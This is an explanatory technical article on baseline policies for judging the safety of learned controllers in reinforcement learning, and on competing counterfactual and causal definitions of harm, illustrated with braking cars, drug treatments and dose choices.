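# Baseline policies as a reference for judging the safety of learned controllers

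## Controllers, constraints and baseline policies

A baseline policy is a way of controlling a machine or process that people already trust and use as a comparison for new ones. For a car it may be hard braking, for a factory the controller now in service, for a patient the standard course of treatment. Such comparisons matter most for learned controllers, which a computer develops through trial and error or from recorded data rather than from rules written by an engineer. A learned controller can outperform a hand-built one, but its makers can rarely prove how it will behave in a new situation. A baseline gives them a definite standard for judging it. Depending on the method, the comparison defines what counts as harm, restricts what the controller may do while it learns, limits how far a new controller may depart from an old one, or determines when the old one takes over.

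If a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall on a road of unknown friction, one possible baseline policy is to brake as hard as the tyres allow. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) simulates a similar case, in which a rover drives on a U-shaped track with a friction coefficient (roughly, the tyres' grip as a fraction of the vehicle's weight) drawn at random between 0.3 and 1.0 for each run. The baseline policy brakes at full strength while steering towards the middle of the track.

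### States, actions and rewards

The *state* of the car is everything about it at one instant that affects what happens next: its distance $d$ from the wall, its speed $v$ and its position across the road. The *action* is what the controller chooses at that instant, here an amount of braking and steering. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Control engineers also call a policy a feedback controller, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the two names interchangeably. The *learner policy* is the policy in training, whose safety is in question.

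After each action the controller receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. In the braking task from *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the reward is minus the square of the deceleration, so gentler braking scores higher. A policy that maximised only this reward would never brake and would hit the wall. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its value.

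Put together, these pieces form a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function $r$, a discount factor, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial, for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

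$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Vaskov and colleagues treat unknown friction as random. They write the next state as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$, where $f$ is a fixed function and $\xi_t$ stands for friction and every other outside influence the controller does not choose. With these influences fixed, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so one can replay the same stretch of road with a different controller.

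### A limit on the total and a limit at every moment

A *constraint function* $g$ is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. For the wall, $g$ can be $-d$, which is negative before the car reaches the wall and positive once the car has gone past the wall's face. When $g$ is positive, its value is the *constraint violation*.

The classical constrained Markov decision process puts a limit on an expected total. Each step carries a cost $c$, and the policy must keep $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)]$ within a budget $b$. With a cost of 1 for each collision and a budget of 0.01, a car that crashes once in a hundred trips complies (discounting aside). Using $g$ itself as the cost is worse. Suppose $g$ runs through −30, −20, −10 and then +1 as the car reaches the wall and strikes it. The total is −59, comfortably below zero, because the open road earlier in the trip has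 paid for the crash. Vaskov and colleagues therefore limit the largest value instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t g(s_t)\Big] \le 0.$$

In the example the maximum is positive, so the trip fails. Over an endless run, a wide safety margin on one trip cannot offset a crash on another, even though the constraint takes an expectation over trips. Discounting shrinks a safe car's negative values towards zero, so their maximum is never below zero and cannot cancel the positive maximum from a crash. If the run stops after a fixed number of steps, a safe trip's maximum can be negative, and it can then offset a crash.

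Yang and colleagues note that when costs are never negative and the budget is exactly zero, a limit on the total is the same as a limit at every step. With a positive budget, a limit on the total can still bound the probability of ever being unsafe, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves. For a run of $T+1$ steps and a tolerated probability $\delta$, it assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one. Without discounting, these costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$, and the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most that expected number. The converse fails, since a car that hits the wall in one run out of a hundred, and then scrapes along it for fifty steps, is unsafe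 with probability 0.01 but has an expected count of 0.5. A stricter form in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the expectation and requires the discounted total to stay within budget with probability 1.

### Turning a limit into a price

The most common way to solve such problems is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns the limit into a penalty. Let $C(\pi)$ be the quantity under the limit and $b$ the limit. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises $J(\pi) - w\,(C(\pi) - b)$, where the multiplier $w \ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of violation. It alternates between improving the policy with $w$ fixed and updating the multiplier by $w \leftarrow \max(0,\; w + \eta\,(C(\pi) - b))$, with a small step size $\eta$. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy complies, so the designer doesn't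 have to guess the right penalty in advance. However, the multiplier's adjustment lags behind the policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the method's well-known swings between unsafe and overly conservative policies to this delay.

All this assumes that some policy can satisfy the constraint. If the car starts 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can slow by at most 5 m/s each second, it needs 40 metres to stop and has no time to steer clear. If each collision counts as 1 in $C(\pi)$ and the limit $b$ is zero, $C(\pi) - b$ equals 1 whatever the policy does, so every round adds $\eta$ to the multiplier. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier reaches 10 after a thousand rounds and 10,000 after a million. If a collision is unavoidable from only one start in a hundred, the multiplier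 rises more slowly, but it still grows by $0.01\eta$ a round after the policy has learned to avoid all other collisions, and eventually the reward hardly affects training.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, prove the corresponding result for a method with a separate multiplier for each starting state. The multiplier goes to infinity for states from which no policy can meet the limit, so they treat a very large multiplier as a sign of such a state. A single shared multiplier can't identify these states, and Vaskov and colleagues warn that its growth destabilises learning. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, recall an earlier result that, where a safe policy does exist, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy for the penalised problem the best one for the constrained problem too.

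Engineers often avoid this problem by starting every training run in a clearly safe state, such as a standstill in the middle of the road. Vaskov and colleagues object that the learner then rarely encounters states close to danger and may behave badly in them. In some environments, other drivers or outside forces can also push the car into a state where a crash is unavoidable, wherever it began. Schoellig and colleagues describe another option, a soft constraint, in which the designer replaces $g \le 0$ with $g \le \varepsilon$ and penalises the slack $\varepsilon$. This keeps the problem solvable, but the designer must choose the penalty, and the method does not distinguish crashes the controller caused from those that were already unavoidable when it took control.

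### The viability kernel

To separate them, one needs to know which states are hopeless. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some sequence of actions can still avoid every constraint violation. In the notation of Vaskov and colleagues, lightly simplified,

$$\mathrm{Viab} = \{\, s_0 : \text{for every } \xi \text{ there are actions } a_0, a_1, \dots \text{ with } g(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \,\}.$$

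States outside the kernel may look safe at present. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but no action it takes can prevent a collision.

A given policy has a kernel of its own. For the baseline policy $\mu$, it is the set of states from which following $\mu$ avoids every violation:

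$$\mathrm{Viab}^{\mu} = \{\, s_0 : \text{for every } \xi,\; g(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \text{ when } a_t = \mu(s_t) \,\}.$$

Since following $\mu$ is only one way of choosing actions, this set always lies inside the full kernel. In the braking task of Yang and colleagues, the car can brake but not steer, so full braking is always its safest action, and the kernel of the full-braking policy is the full kernel. A planner that checked for collisions only a few tenths of a second ahead braked too late and crashed from states in which full braking would have saved it. A learned policy had a small kernel after 10 rounds of training, but after 10,000 rounds its kernel covered nearly all of the full kernel.

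If the car can steer, full braking is no longer the best it can do. Suppose the wall extends two metres across the car's path, with open road beside it. We treat the car as a point that commits to either full braking or a full swerve, and let $A$ be the greatest acceleration its tyres can deliver in any direction.

Braking from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2A)$, so the braking kernel consists of the states with $d \ge v^2/(2A)$. For the swerve, the car has to move sideways by $y = 2$ metres. At sideways acceleration $A$ this takes a time of $\sqrt{2y/A}$, during which the car travels $v\sqrt{2y/A}$ forward. It is viable if either manoeuvre works, so the full kernel consists of the states with

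$$d \;\ge\; \min\!\left(\frac{v^2}{2A},\; v\sqrt{\frac{2y}{A}}\right).$$

The braking distance grows with the square of the speed and the swerving distance only in proportion to it. Above $v = \sqrt{8yA}$, which is about 9 m/s when $A$ is 5 m/s², the swerve needs less room. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the figures at 20 m/s are these:

| Friction coefficient | Distance needed to brake | Distance needed to swerve | Only swerving saves the car at |
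|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 m | 13 m | 13 to 20 m |
| 0.5 | 40 m | 18 m | 18 to 40 m |
| 0.3 | 67 m | 23 m | 23 to 67 m |

At 30 metres on the middle road, the car is inside the viability kernel but outside the braking kernel. It can avoid the wall by swerving, but if it brakes, it hits the wall at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 30} = 10$ m/s. When the friction could be anything from 0.3 to 1.0, both definitions require safety on every possible road, so the minimum distances are those in the bottom row, 67 metres for the braking kernel and 23 metres for the viability kernel.

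A real car has to turn before it can move sideways and needs room to straighten out afterwards, so the swerving distances are somewhat too short, though braking while steering would shorten the real ones a little. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) uses a model that includes the turning and keeps the rule of one manoeuvre at a time. It also finds that at higher speeds a car that may swerve needs less distance than one that can only brake.

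Few real systems allow such a neat calculation. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the computation required by the standard method for finding the full kernel grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The kernel of a fixed policy is much easier to check, since one can simulate the policy from a given state and see whether it fails. For this reason, Vaskov and colleagues used the kernel of their braking policy to approximate the full kernel. They noted that a baseline with evasive steering would have given a closer approximation.

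### A yardstick and a substitute driver

A baseline can serve two different purposes. One is as a standard of comparison that shows what would have happened otherwise, and a baseline used this way is called the *default policy*. It never has to drive the real car, because a simulation of it or a record of past trips is enough. A default policy that ends in a collision is still useful, because it shows how bad that collision would have been.

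When the baseline takes over driving, it has to work on the real road, from whatever state the car is in. A *backup policy* is guaranteed to bring the car to states where it can stay safely, such as a standstill. A *fallback policy* can also take control, but without that guarantee. The baseline's own kernel determines how late it can take over. At 20 m/s on the middle road, braking must begin at least 40 metres from the wall. If the friction is known only to lie between 0.3 and 1.0, braking must begin at least 67 metres away, although 20 metres would have been enough on a dry road.

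Braking can be tolerable as a yardstick but harmful as a fallback. Suppose the learner has begun to swerve at 30 metres and would miss the wall. As a yardstick, braking only sets a low standard, which the learner beats. A supervising system that replaced the swerve with braking at that moment would cause a crash.

### Absolute and relative requirements

"Never hit the wall" is an absolute requirement: it refers to the wall and to no other driver. "Do no worse than braking" is a relative one. Vaskov and colleagues write its simplest version by putting the baseline's own expected violation where the zero used to be:

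$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\max_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t g(s_t)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \max_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t g(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The left side refers to the learner and the right side to the baseline. Because of the outer maximum on the right, the learner need not stay further from the wall than safety requires, even when the baseline keeps a wide margin.

If every trip starts inside the braking kernel, the right side is zero and the two requirements are the same. Outside the kernel, they differ. At 10 metres on the middle road, the learner cannot meet the absolute requirement, but it can always meet the relative one by copying the baseline. This removes the cause of the penalty weight's runaway growth.

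In return, the relative requirement lets the learner repeat the baseline's mistakes. At 30 metres, the absolute requirement obliges the learner to swerve, while the relative one allows it to brake and hit the wall at 10 m/s, because the baseline would do the same. How much this matters depends on how many states are in one kernel but not the other, which depends on the choice of baseline.

Another weakness of the formula, which Vaskov and colleagues point out themselves, is that it compares averages. Suppose half the trips start at 30 metres and half at 50, and a violation is measured by the speed of impact, ignoring discounting. A driver that only brakes hits the wall at 10 m/s from 30 metres and stops in time from 50, so its average is 5 m/s. A learner that swerves clear from 30 metres but carelessly hits the wall at 8 m/s on every trip from 50 averages 4 m/s. The learner passes, although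 it crashes on half its trips, all of which braking would have completed safely. Comparing the two drivers trip by trip, on the same road with the same friction, avoids this problem. *Counterfactual harm* is based on this kind of comparison. It is how much worse the actual outcome is than the one the default policy would have produced in the same circumstances, or zero if it is no worse.

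## Defining harm by comparison with a default action

When doctors, courts and philosophers ask whether somebody was harmed, they make the same kind of comparison as replaying a trip with a different driver. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this comparison into a formula for any single decision. They started from the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, the *counterfactual comparative account*. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

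Taken literally, the account has odd results. Suppose a man considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so by this account the man has harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by comparing the action with a *default action*, $\bar a$. If the default is to keep the clubs, keeping them does no harm. But if the friend has already paid for the clubs in a shop, the default is to hand them over, so a clerk who withholds them harms him. The default might be a placebo when judging a new drug, or standard care in a negligence claim.

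### What "the same circumstances" means

The comparison requires a way to work out what would have happened to this particular patient under a different treatment. A *structural causal model* provides one. It consists of a set of variables, arrows that run from causes to effects, and a function for each variable,

$$x^i = f_i(pa_i,\, e^i).$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the variable's direct causes within the model, and the noise variable $e^i$ stands for everything else that affects it, such as a patient's genes. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise. The friction and other outside influences $\xi_t$ in the car example play the same role as $e^i$.

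To answer a what-if question, one first infers from what happened which noise values are possible and how likely each is. One then replaces the actual action with the default and recomputes the outcome with the same noise values, which are what "the same circumstances" refers to.

### The formula

Let $U(a,x,y)$ be the person's utility, a number for how well off she is when action $a$ in context $x$ leads to outcome $y$. The context covers whatever the action cannot affect, such as her medical history. The harm is

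$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

$Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced with the same noise, and $y^*$ runs over its possible values. Each value's probability is conditioned on what actually happened, because the actual outcome gives information about the noise. The last factor is the utility the person lost compared with the default, or zero if she lost none. Without the maximum, cases where the default would have turned out worse would offset cases where it would have turned out better.

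The benefit $b(a,x,y)$ has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The expected harm of an action is the average of $h$ over its possible outcomes. The definition must be extended further for a controller that acts many times in a row.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

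In the causal model, each patient's survival depends on three independent traits. Half of patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default action is no treatment. The expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies under the treatment but would have survived without it.

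Treatment 1 fails only patients who are resistant and not robust, and they would have died untreated, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills everyone with the allergy, including robust patients, who would have survived untreated. Patients who are both allergic and robust make up $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ of the total, so treatment 2 harms 10% of all patients, or half of those it kills.

### Weighing harm against benefit

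In any single comparison either the harm or the benefit is zero, and the benefit minus the harm is simply the difference in utility. Averaging over all cases gives the main theorem about the formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a,x] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x].$$

Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. For both, expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3, which equals the improvement in survival from 50% to 80%. The same equation applies to the careless driver of the previous section, whose impact speed averaged 4 m/s, compared with 5 m/s for the braking driver. Relative to braking, the careless driver has an average benefit of 5 m/s and an average harm of 4 m/s, which gives the 1 m/s difference between their average impact speeds.

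It follows that anyone who maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty, which gives the *harm-penalised utility*

$$V(a,x,y) = U(a,x,y) - \lambda\, h(a,x,y).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *harm aversion*. Each additional unit of expected harm requires $1+\lambda$ units of expected benefit to offset it. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Treatment 2 would match treatment 1's score if the allergy affected about 13% of patients instead of 20%.

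Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises the variance of her return never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. This penalty does not distinguish the market's ordinary swings from the effects of the assistant's actions. An assistant that penalises harm, with her original investment as the default, makes the trade once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, because the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

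Richens and colleagues prove that no fixed score, such as one that counts a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, can replace counterfactuals in every environment. A second population could have the same survival rates but with the harms reversed, so that treatment 1 kills some patients who would have lived untreated and treatment 2 kills none. If a score depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, each treatment's average score is the same in both populations. The score therefore ranks the treatments the same way in both, and in one of them it ranks the more harmful treatment higher. The theorem requires only that the possible utilities of the default and of two other actions overlap, and retraining the system in the new population doesn't help. Because populations with the same survival rates can differ in harm, harm is also difficult to estimate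 from trial results.

### Choosing a drug dose

To see how much harm aversion matters in a realistic decision, Richens and colleagues applied it to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a model of its effects from an earlier meta-analysis of randomised trials. The model predicts the improvement $y$ in a patient's symptom score from the daily dose $a$ in milligrams:

$$y = \theta_1 a + \theta_2 f(a) + \varepsilon.$$

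The curve $f$ makes the benefit level off and then decline as the dose rises. The coefficients $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are random, with averages of 0.937 and −1.156, so the drug makes some patients worse. The utility is the improvement, and the default is a dose of zero. The noise $\varepsilon$ is the same with and without the drug, so it cancels out when harm is calculated.

The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, lowering the dose removes much of the harm but little of the improvement. A dose that halves the expected harm loses 0.2% of the improvement, and one that cuts the harm by 90% loses 2%.

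These percentages correspond to small absolute changes. With the published parameters, the formula gives an expected improvement of about 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Reducing the harm by 90% therefore removes less than a hundredth of a point of harm and lowers the expected improvement by about a fifth of a point, which is why $\lambda$ has to be so large to change the dose. Richens and colleagues consider a large value appropriate because medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. The calculation includes side effects, the usual reason for keeping a dose low, only if they affect the symptom score.

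### A definition based on causes

Other philosophers define a harmful event as one that causes someone to be worse off. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) calls this causal account a popular alternative to the counterfactual account. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) formalize the idea in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

The counterfactual account of harm has a problem known as preemption. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball strikes his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues replace this test with Halpern's definition of *actual causation*. Under that definition, an action rather than some alternative causes an outcome if switching to the alternative would change the outcome while some freely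 chosen set of other facts stays as it actually was. The cannonball did not actually kill the man. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

Instead of a default action, Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* $d$, a level of wellbeing that depends on the situation. An action harms a person under two conditions:

- the utility of the actual outcome is below $d$;
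- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If $d$ is the friend's utility without golf clubs, the first condition fails, so the man who keeps his clubs harms nobody. *Strict harm* adds a third condition, that the alternative would not actually have left the person worse off.

A self-driving car example from Beckers and colleagues shows what the third condition adds. The car is about to hit a stationary vehicle and steers into a safety fence instead, injuring its passenger, Bob. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. If the default action is to do nothing, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a benefit of 0.5 and no harm. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility $d$ to 1 and hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle. Under that assumption, Bob would have been unhurt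 without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would actually have left him worse off.

For the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d,\, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

where $o$ is the actual outcome and $o'$ the better one that the alternative would have caused. If several alternatives qualify, the largest value counts. They apply this to the two treatments, with the utility of being cured as the default. Each treatment leaves 20% of patients dead, and these deaths divide as follows:

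| Share of all patients who die and | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |
| would have lived only with the other treatment | 16% | 6% |
| would have died in any case | 4% | 4% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

The 4% who would have died in any case are the same patients in both columns. Under treatment 1 they die of the disease, which the treatment does not affect. Under treatment 2 the allergic reaction kills them before the disease can, just as the heart attack preempted the cannonball, so Beckers and colleagues count them as harmed.

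Beckers and colleagues object that, with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Anyone who wanted only to minimise harm would leave patients untreated rather than give them treatment 2. Richens and colleagues instead maximise harm-penalised utility, which is $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ for treatment 2 and 0.5 for no treatment, so leaving patients untreated is better only if $\lambda$ is above 3. They would also change the default for a doctor who neglects a duty to treat. Compared with treatment 1, leaving a patient untreated has an expected harm of 0.3. Beckers and colleagues reply that if the answer changes with the default, the original question of whether the action did harm remains open.

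Richens and colleagues reply that 16% is the wrong figure for a treatment that never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment. Drug trials usually measure harm against a placebo, not against the best available treatment for each individual. They also point out that searching through alternatives and fixed facts becomes impractical in large models and cannot handle the continuous doses of the aripiprazole model. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable but expect most practical models to have only a few variables.

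### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues test an earlier version of the causal definition on the case of a soldier drowning in a river. His officer could swim out to save him, but two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

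If the default action is to attempt a rescue, the counterfactual formula gives zero harm, because the first sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Under the causal definition, however, the fact that the first sharpshooter did not shoot can be held fixed. If the officer then attempts a rescue, the second sharpshooter also holds fire and the soldier lives, so the officer's decision caused the death. It also harmed the soldier, because the default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, or killing him could never count as harm. The condition for strict harm doesn't rule out harm either, since the soldier would have been dead after a rescue attempt too, which is no worse.

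Richens and colleagues regard this as a false accusation, because it depends on a rescue that could never have succeeded. They hold that causing a bad outcome is necessary but not sufficient for harm.

Beckers and colleagues respond with a simpler case. An officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot a man, but one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders. The man dies either way. It seems natural to say that the officer caused the death by giving the order, but much less so if the officer gives no order, even though the causal structure is the same. They see this as a difficulty for theories of causation in general and set it aside. They also treat harm as morally neutral, since a forest fire can harm people too. The verdict that an officer harmed a soldier still stands, but it is easier to accept because it does not imply that the officer is to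 blame.

The case is also a problem for the counterfactual formula. Nobody was coming to rescue the soldier, so he would have drowned without the second sharpshooter's bullet. By the basic formula, the sharpshooter did not harm him, although Richens and colleagues think he obviously did. For cases of preemption they offer a *path-specific* version, which measures an action's effect only along chosen causal routes and keeps the other routes as they actually were. If the model includes drowning as a separate event, holding fixed the fact that the soldier did not drown makes the shot count as harmful.

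Under the same method, the officer would also be guilty if the first sharpshooter's inaction were held fixed. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this but say it is not the question people mean to ask. Beckers and colleagues object that, without a principle for choosing the routes, the modeller can tailor the result. Their own definition leaves no such choice, because any set of actual facts that leads to a better outcome is sufficient, so it cannot clear the officer.

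## Objections to counterfactual harm

In the two-treatment example, a causal model specified which patients would have survived untreated. Doctors rarely have such a model. A patient receives one treatment, and nobody sees how she would have fared on the other. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment decisions on these unseen outcomes, and other statisticians have raised related objections.

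### What a trial can reveal

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022), who defend the counterfactual approach, invent a trial in which 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. The drug may save a share $b$ of patients and kill a share $h$. Everyone else has the same outcome either way, so $b - h = 0.49 - 0.21 = 0.28$.

The patients whom the drug kills must come from the 21% who would survive without it, so $h$ is at most 0.21. It could also be zero, if all of those patients would survive with the drug too. The trial is therefore compatible with any harm from 0 to 21%, and with any benefit from 28% to 49%. In general, if a share $p_1$ survives with the treatment and a share $p_0$ without it,

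$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

The term $1-p_1$ appears because anyone the treatment kills is among the treated patients who die. Enlarging the trial does not bring the two limits closer. They meet only if everybody or nobody survives in one arm, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

In the earlier example, a trial that recorded only survival could establish only that each treatment harms between 0 and 20% of patients. It therefore could not distinguish treatment 1, which harms no one, from treatment 2, which harms 10% of patients.

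Koch and Imai (2025) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that, even with ideal randomised data, one can compare policies by a counterfactual criterion only if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of a single treatment. Harm is not such a sum, because it depends on two outcomes together, such as a patient dying with the treatment when they would have lived without it. When there are only two treatment options, any criterion that meets this condition ranks policies the same way as some ordinary score of actual outcomes. With three or more options, its ranking can differ from that of any such score. For example, a judge who chooses between release, supervision and detention could add a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released.

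### Adding a survey to the trial

Mueller and Pearl narrow the limits by adding a survey of patients who chose for themselves. In their example, men and women respond alike in the trial, and 70% of each sex choose the drug in the survey. The survival rate is 70% both for men who chose the drug and for men who avoided it.

The men who chose the drug and survived make up $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of all men. But when the trial gave the drug to men regardless of their wishes, only 49% survived in total. None of the men who would have avoided the drug can therefore survive on it. The same reasoning for men without the drug completes the table:

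| | Men who would choose the drug (70%) | Men who would avoid it (30%) | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive with the drug | 70% | 0% | 49% |
| Survive without it | 0% | 70% | 21% |

The drug saves 49% of all men and kills 21%. Among women, 27% of those who chose the drug survived, compared with 70% of those who avoided it. By the same calculation, the drug saves 28% of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman can take it without hesitation while a man must weigh the benefit against the risk, although the trial alone gives no reason to treat them differently.

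Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers so that the limits meet exactly, which seldom happens with real data. The method also requires that the trial and the survey sample the same population, and that patients respond to the drug the same way in both. They acknowledge that taking part in a trial can create fears and expectations that change the response.

### Harm as a difference between averages

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer an alternative definition. A treatment does *interventionist harm* to a patient if people who share her known, relevant features $l$ do worse on average with it than without it:

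$$\mathbb{E}[U_1 \mid l] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[U_0 \mid l],$$

where $U_1$ and $U_0$ are the utilities with and without treatment. Each average involves only one treatment, so a trial can measure both.

By this definition the drug does not harm men as a whole, since it raises their survival from 21% to 49%. Mueller and Pearl objected that such an analysis misses the men whom the drug kills. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that the survey also shows which treatment a man would choose, and that this choice can be treated like any of his other features. Among men who would avoid the drug, it cuts survival from 70% to zero, which is interventionist harm, so the averages reveal both the harm and which men would suffer it.

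Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement holds whenever there are two treatments and the outcome is life or death. Trial and survey data establish that some counterfactual harm exists exactly when they establish interventionist harm among those who would choose the treatment or those who would avoid it. The theorem covers whether the data can prove that harm exists, but not how much there is. In the earlier example, under either definition, survival rates alone don't prove that treatment 2 causes harm, but a doctor who knew about the fatal allergy from biology would still have a 10% harm to consider.

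Mueller and Pearl also see a practical use for estimates of harm. If doctors found a marker for the men whom the drug kills and withheld the drug from those men, male survival would rise from 49% to 70%. In their example, the men's own preference is such a marker, and letting men choose whether to take the drug already gives 70% survival. Supporters and critics of counterfactual harm would both adopt this policy, because it also maximises expected survival.

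### When avoiding harm costs lives

Maximising expected survival and limiting counterfactual harm conflict when no such marker exists. A policy that maximises expected survival has the fewest expected deaths by definition, so a policy that also tries to limit counterfactual harm can at best match it. Sarvet and Stensrud warn policymakers that under a counterfactual criterion, "in general, more people will die".

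In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) describe a player who must fire one of two guns. The usual gun kills with probability 1/6 and the new one with probability 1/7, independently. The probability that the new gun saves a player whom the usual gun would have killed is $\tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac67 = \tfrac{6}{42}$, and the probability that it kills a player who would have lived is $\tfrac56 \cdot \tfrac17 = \tfrac{5}{42}$. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the harm outweighs the benefit by ten to six, and the player should keep the usual gun, even though it is more likely to kill. This weighting corresponds to a harm aversion of $\lambda = 1$ in harm-penalised utility, and any value above 0.2 leads to the same choice.

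The advice not to switch is absurd for guns, but Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a case with the same numbers where it is less absurd. An old snakebite antidote fails for the one-sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails for the one-seventh with an unrelated condition. Switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. For the guns, where only chance determines who dies, they propose averaging over chance first and then comparing the survival probabilities, 5/6 and 6/7. The new gun is then better however heavily one weighs harm.

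Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that this repair usually removes the asymmetry between harm and benefit that it was meant to preserve. They accept the original calculation and apply it to a judge's bail decision. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would commit no new crime if released, and 6/7 would commit none under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of arrestees and causes one for about 12%. A judge may reasonably give more weight to the harm done by state coercion and choose release.

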